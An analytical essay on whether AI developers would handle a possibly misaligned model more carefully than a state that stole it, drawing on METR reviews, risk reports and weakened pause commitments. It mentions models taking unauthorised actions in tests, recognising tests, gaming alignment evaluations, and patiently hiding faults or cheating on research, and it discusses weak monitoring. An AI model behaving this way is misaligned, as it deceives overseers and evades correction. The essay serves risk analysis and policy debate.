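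### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders know more about how some American developers use their models internally than about how Chinese developers do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the participating companies might go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese company did.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that its safeguards would probably limit many kinds of harm anyway. It also lists the ways these conclusions could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

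Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's July models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

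A model's limited abilities protect a thief who steals it as much as they protect Anthropic. Neither will have that protection from the more capable models that a state would most want to steal.

The review was fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove any passage, though it removed nothing. Two later studies had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself and had updated this one since its previous report.

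METR could state its main conclusions freely in the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That aim is reasonable for a developer worried about losing its lead, but removing the evidence makes it harder for outsiders to check how carefully the developer is using that lead.

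Anthropic has disclosed several lapses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its models' unauthorised actions during tests partly to two alignment faults that the company had described when it released earlier models but had not eliminated. A Chinese company with a similar record might have told nobody, so it would be a mistake to count these disclosures only against Anthropic.

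### Weaker promises to stop

The Future of Life Institute's expert panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, replaced its commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it change its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warns that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative.

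A theft could trigger these exceptions. If the thief used the stolen model without proper safeguards, the developer could cite the thief as a reckless competitor and relax its own rules. So even if the developer was more careful than the thief before the theft, it might not stay more careful for long.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about this record between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, and that its newer compliance framework has no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility, and pointed to costly steps it had taken for safety, such as adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons and delaying the release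 of Mythos.

About a month later Anthropic announced its training delay, so a company can evidently drop a promise and still be willing to slow down, though nothing obliges it to do so again.

### Chinese rules and secret projects

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has a full framework. The panel gave them some credit for China's laws, technical standards and official guidance, but called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

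China's AI rules mainly cover services offered to the public. The national measures on generative AI that took effect in 2023 exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a stolen model that a company used only for its own research.

Passive companies might still stop more reliably than independent ones if the government told them to, and Beijing could give all of them the same order at once. The United States can also intervene. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June. In both countries, the government's willingness to stop may matter more than the company's after a state steals a model.

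None of this evidence covers secret state projects. The institute grades companies, CAISI tests models that it can download or rent, and METR studies developers that give it access. Amodei's warning about a secret Chinese military model is a guess, and his company competes with Chinese developers. A secret project might have excellent engineers, strict access controls and no need to impress investors, but it might also punish anyone who reported a fault. A secret American project would be just as hard to judge from outside.

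### Why a thief would probably take less care

A thief usually starts behind, and a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. If the theft puts a state six months ahead of where it would have been, four months of safety testing would use up most of the gain. The developer must also decide how much of its lead to use for testing, but it can expect to build the next model itself.

The thief also knows less about the model. Anthropic gives four main grounds for believing that it hasn't missed any severe, pervasive misalignment in its models: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, its knowledge of how it trained these particular models, and its tests of the finished ones. A thief with only the weights could repeat the tests, but it would have to rely on whatever Anthropic had published for the rest. It would be in a worse position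 to judge the model even if its engineers were just as good and just as worried.

Someone who uses a stolen model in secret also escapes constraints that its developer faces. A developer whose model hurts somebody may be sued, lose customers or have to answer questions from legislators. Its employees can resign in protest or speak to journalists. These pressures are imperfect, since only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy. But an engineer on a secret project who thinks the model is dangerous may have nobody to tell except the official who ordered its use.

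Willingness to steal a model is a fair sign of recklessness in criminals, but a poor one in governments, since even cautious governments routinely steal secrets.

### Why it might take more

A government whose first concern is staying in power has a strong reason to avoid AI that nobody can control. The September 2025 version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* treats the loss of human control as a serious risk, though the framework is only guidance. Amodei thinks China might join limited international safety testing, because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in its interest too.

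However, a government may mean something narrower by control. Anthropic has evidence that DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe answers, which suggests that Chinese developers prioritize avoiding forbidden subjects. A model that avoids all of those subjects could still cheat on the research it does for its developers.

The thief may also distrust a model it did not train, especially if it suspects that the developer planted a flaw. It might keep the model on isolated computers, check its code and give it few permissions. These precautions would also make sense against misalignment. But the thief would benefit most from the theft by letting many copies of the model do research with little supervision, so it would have to give up much of that benefit to stay cautious. Its distrust would probably fade after several months of good work, but a patient misaligned model would also do good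 work during those months.

A state also does not face some of the pressures that make companies hurry. It does not have to release a product before a competitor does or show investors growing revenue, so a patient government could in principle spend longer on safety than the leading American companies do.

A state thief could be careful for these reasons, but the reasons to expect less care seem stronger. A suspicious thief may test the model more, but without its training history, the thief wouldn't know what to test for. This disadvantage is likely to be small for crude faults, which any competent user would notice, and larger for subtle ones.

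### Are the leading holders clearly more careful?

The claim is easy to accept if a criminal group gets the model or the weights are published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also probably more careful than the Chinese companies most likely to receive a stolen model. The three developers have published more detailed plans, test for more dangers and have let outsiders look at some of their internal work. The claim is doubtful for xAI, whose overall grade is below those of two Chinese companies, so the argument for protecting "the developer" depends on which developer it is.

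The evidence doesn't clearly show that even the leading developers are more careful than the likely thieves, because most of it doesn't cover the way a thief would use the model. A state thief would use it in secret, for research, so the relevant comparison is with how American developers use models before releasing them. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that companies had given too little attention to the risks of such use. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use, and it had completed that testing only after a period of broad internal use.

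It is even less certain that the leaders are more willing to stop. Anthropic has paused training, and OpenAI withdrew the model behind the Hugging Face attack. No Chinese company is known to have done anything similar, but outsiders would not necessarily have heard.

### Is anyone careful enough for the difference to matter?

No company in the index scored above a D+ for existential safety, and the panel judged even the better attempts "entirely inadequate". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

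If alignment is hard, better safety practice may make little difference. Suppose a model has a dangerous hidden fault. The developer has a 50% chance of finding it and, if it does, an 80% chance of withdrawing the model. For the thief, those chances are 25% and 40%. The developer therefore avoids the danger 40% of the time and the thief 10%, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the fault were so hard to find that each party's chance of finding it fell to a fifth, those figures would drop to 8% and 2%, and the difference would shrink to six points.

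But a developer could stop without finding a fault, by refusing to use any sufficiently capable model that it cannot show to be safe. A holder that followed this rule 80% of the time would avoid the danger in about 80% of cases, however well hidden the fault was, provided its tests did not wrongly show the model to be safe. The rule has a serious drawback, because the holder would also leave many harmless models unused.

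If alignment is hard, differences in testing matter less, and a developer's willingness to stop without proof of danger matters much more. The commitment that Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning was roughly a commitment to stop in this way. No leading developer now has a firm commitment to do so on its own. The sceptics are therefore largely right about current developers, but their argument would fail for a developer that restored such a commitment and kept it.

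Their argument also doesn't show that theft is harmless. Even if the developer is no more careful than the thief, a second careless user of the same model can add danger, as in the earlier risk calculation.

### Could a rival's copy be a check on the holder?

Some people would worry about a company or government that had the only superintelligence, even if its safety practices were excellent, because it might be able to ignore courts, elections and foreign rivals. Hall made a similar argument about the American atomic monopoly. On this view, a theft that gives a rival the same model could prevent something worse.

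The current limits on the companies that hold these models are weak enough to take this concern seriously. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract as a result. But when journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed about 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits, because a human had made the final decision. A developer's restraint offers limited protection if the developer cannot see how a powerful customer uses the model.

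Amodei accepts part of the worry. In his reply to Calvin, he called "strong antibodies against corporate power" a healthy feature of a free society. He is more afraid that an authoritarian government will gain permanent military superiority. People in other countries could reasonably fear the same of the United States.

Theft is a poor remedy, though. A copy in Beijing might deter an American attack on China, but it would not protect Americans from a company or government that turned AI against them. It would also give the Chinese government a better tool for repressing its citizens. The theft might concentrate power further in the holder's country by giving the government a reason to take control of private developers, as the President partly does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The balance would last only until the holder's next model, unless the thief could steal that too.

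A stolen model can serve as a check only if the thief controls it. As an invented example, suppose that if the model is aligned, a second copy lowers the chance that somebody uses it to dominate everyone else by 10 percentage points, and if the model is misaligned, the second copy raises the chance of a disaster by 30 points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the copy does more good than harm only when the chance of misalignment is below 25%. A reader who fears domination more than accidents could choose a higher threshold, but the case for a second copy still weakens as alignment gets harder.

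Courts, legislatures and independent evaluators can limit whoever holds a model without giving anyone else the weights. These checks are currently incomplete. For example, Anthropic removed METR's most informative evidence. Having several holders under common rules would also spread power more predictably than theft, which gives the model to whoever is best at stealing.

### What evidence would decide the matter

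An experiment could measure how much a thief loses by not having trained the model. Researchers would train a hidden fault into a model, then give one team the weights, the training records and earlier versions, and another team only the weights. If the better-informed team found the fault much more often, that would support the view that developers can be more careful than thieves in ways that help them find faults. If both teams usually failed, that would support the view that nobody's testing is good enough.

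CAISI could make its comparisons fairer by testing American and Chinese models with outside filters off, then testing each company's public service with its filters on. The first test would show what each company had trained into its model, and the second would show how well its service protects the public. Neither would show how companies use models internally. To learn that, METR or a similar group would need the kind of access to a Chinese developer that it has had to American ones.

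The best evidence of a developer's willingness to stop is what it does when it has a lot to lose by stopping. Extending Anthropic's training delay well beyond January while OpenAI or a Chinese company was catching up would be much more convincing than a six-week delay while Anthropic was ahead. Similarly, if a Chinese company withdrew a valuable model because of an alignment fault, or the government ordered it to, that would weaken the assumption that a state thief would rush ahead.

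To judge how restrained a holder would be, it would help to know whether outside evaluators could publish evidence that embarrassed it, and whether a developer could stop a government customer from breaking agreed limits. If neither were possible, it would be more reasonable to fear a sole holder, though theft would still be a bad response.

Evidence about secret projects would probably have to come from defectors, leaked documents or inspections. A government that let inspectors in would already be showing some care, while one that refused might be hiding recklessness or just protecting military secrets, as the United States would also want to do.
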